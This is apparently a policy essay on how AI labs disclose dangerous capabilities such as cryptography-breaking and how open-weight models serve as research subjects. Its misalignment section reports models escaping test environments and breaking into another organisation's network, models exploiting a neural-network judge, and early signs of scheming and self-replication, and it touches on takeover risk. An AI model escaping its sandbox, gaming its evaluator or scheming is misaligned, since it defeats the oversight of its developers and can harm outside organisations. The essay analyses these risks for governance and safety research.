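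The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and will finish critical systems sooner.

Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use, so publishing them carried little risk, and it gave outsiders several months' notice that AI was becoming good at breaking cryptography.

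Defenders were lucky that much of the preparation was already under way. After the July results, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that this ability could not have arrived at a better time, because the world was already moving to new algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). Biology has no comparable replacement programme.

The December announcement fits Pilz and colleagues' account well. Two leading developers discovered a dangerous ability before releasing the models that had it, and told people who could act on it. But outsiders cannot calculate the margin, because the dates needed to work out the head start and the time to disclosure have been withheld. The companies' own preparation could take almost seven months from the announcement, and less well-funded organisations will probably need longer. New algorithms also cannot protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied and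 stored to break later.

The discovery also suggests that the lead may not be large. If two companies can separately find such weaknesses within a few months, a third with a comparable model could probably do it too. The companies note that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Rivals also learned from the announcement that such weaknesses could be found.

Disclosing so little also had a drawback. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. A government that wants companies to report dangerous abilities will need a way to tell the public enough to act on without helping attackers.

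A laboratory that warns about a model can also restrict access to it. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that it would at first let only trusted testers use the strongest of those abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such a restriction gives defenders a head start until someone else has a comparable model.

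### Misuse and misalignment

Everything so far concerns misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm. A test result from one laboratory is useful to everyone here, because the same defence works whichever model the attacker uses. If one model can exploit a flaw in a browser, repairing that flaw protects people from every model that could exploit it.

Tests at a few laboratories give much less warning of misalignment, because whether a model acts against the intentions of its developer or user depends on how its developer trained it. Two models with equal scores on hacking may behave differently when told to stay inside a test environment. If Anthropic finds that Claude respects such limits, we learn very little about whether Kimi or GLM would. Nobody could have predicted Kimi K3's escape from its test environment by testing an American model. Booz Allen describes a more serious incident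 in July, involving Hugging Face, in which a model discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network.

A bad result is more useful to other developers than a good one. DeepSeek's report that its models had learned to exploit a neural network used as a judge gave anyone planning to use such a judge reason to be careful. Cheap copying makes such warnings more relevant because many groups use the same base models, software and reward rules, and a fault in any of these may appear in hundreds of models.

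But even if society learns of misalignment early, it has no obvious way to prepare. Toner explicitly leaves the risk of an AI takeover out of the argument for adaptation buffers. People have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools used by others, but no experience of living with machines more capable than themselves. Stronger network security would help against a model that tries to escape, as it does against criminals, but perhaps not if the model is much better at hacking than the network's defenders.

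Pilz and colleagues identify another problem. A leading developer may correctly recognise that a model is uncontrollable and decide not to use it, but as training gets cheaper, more developers can build a similar model, and eventually one of them may use it. The leader could not safely rely on its own model for defence, and if it slowed down to work on safety, followers would catch up sooner. Developers could agree to pause, but Pilz and colleagues expect this to work only while few of them can build such a model. A long pause would probably need international agreement and close oversight of computing power.

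### Open models as research subjects

A leader's tests are a poor guide to how other models behave, so someone has to study those models directly. People outside the companies can do this when the weights are open. UK AISI notes that some safety research, including part of its own Model Transparency team's work, requires access to a model's weights.

In one example of outside work, a 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory study found early signs of scheming and self-replication in some reasoning models.

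Retraining a model can reveal more than testing it as it stands. Mao and colleagues found that copies of OLMo-2 with equal scores had very different potential. They could show this only because the model's developer had published copies from many stages of pre-training. Their task was arithmetic, but researchers could use a similar design to look for more worrying changes. For example, they could train two copies of a small model in the same way except for the reward, and compare how often each cheats. At TinyZero's cost of under $30 a run, a university group could repeat this many times. Outsiders can do such experiments on a closed model only as far as the company allows.

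Results from small models have limits. Testing a model that cannot carry out a long plan will not show whether a stronger one would use that skill to deceive its developer. Open models are also months behind the leading companies' models, so a problem may appear in those first. The findings apply most directly to the thousands of models that people build from the same open weights, which are also the least likely to have had any other safety testing.

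The same access lets anyone remove a model's safeguards, which is a good reason to keep the most dangerous models closed. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative may reduce visibility more than they reduce risk, because users will move to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools. In one survey Gomes cites, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is good evidence that people evade rules about ordinary chatbots, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could obtain a model whose weights have not been released.
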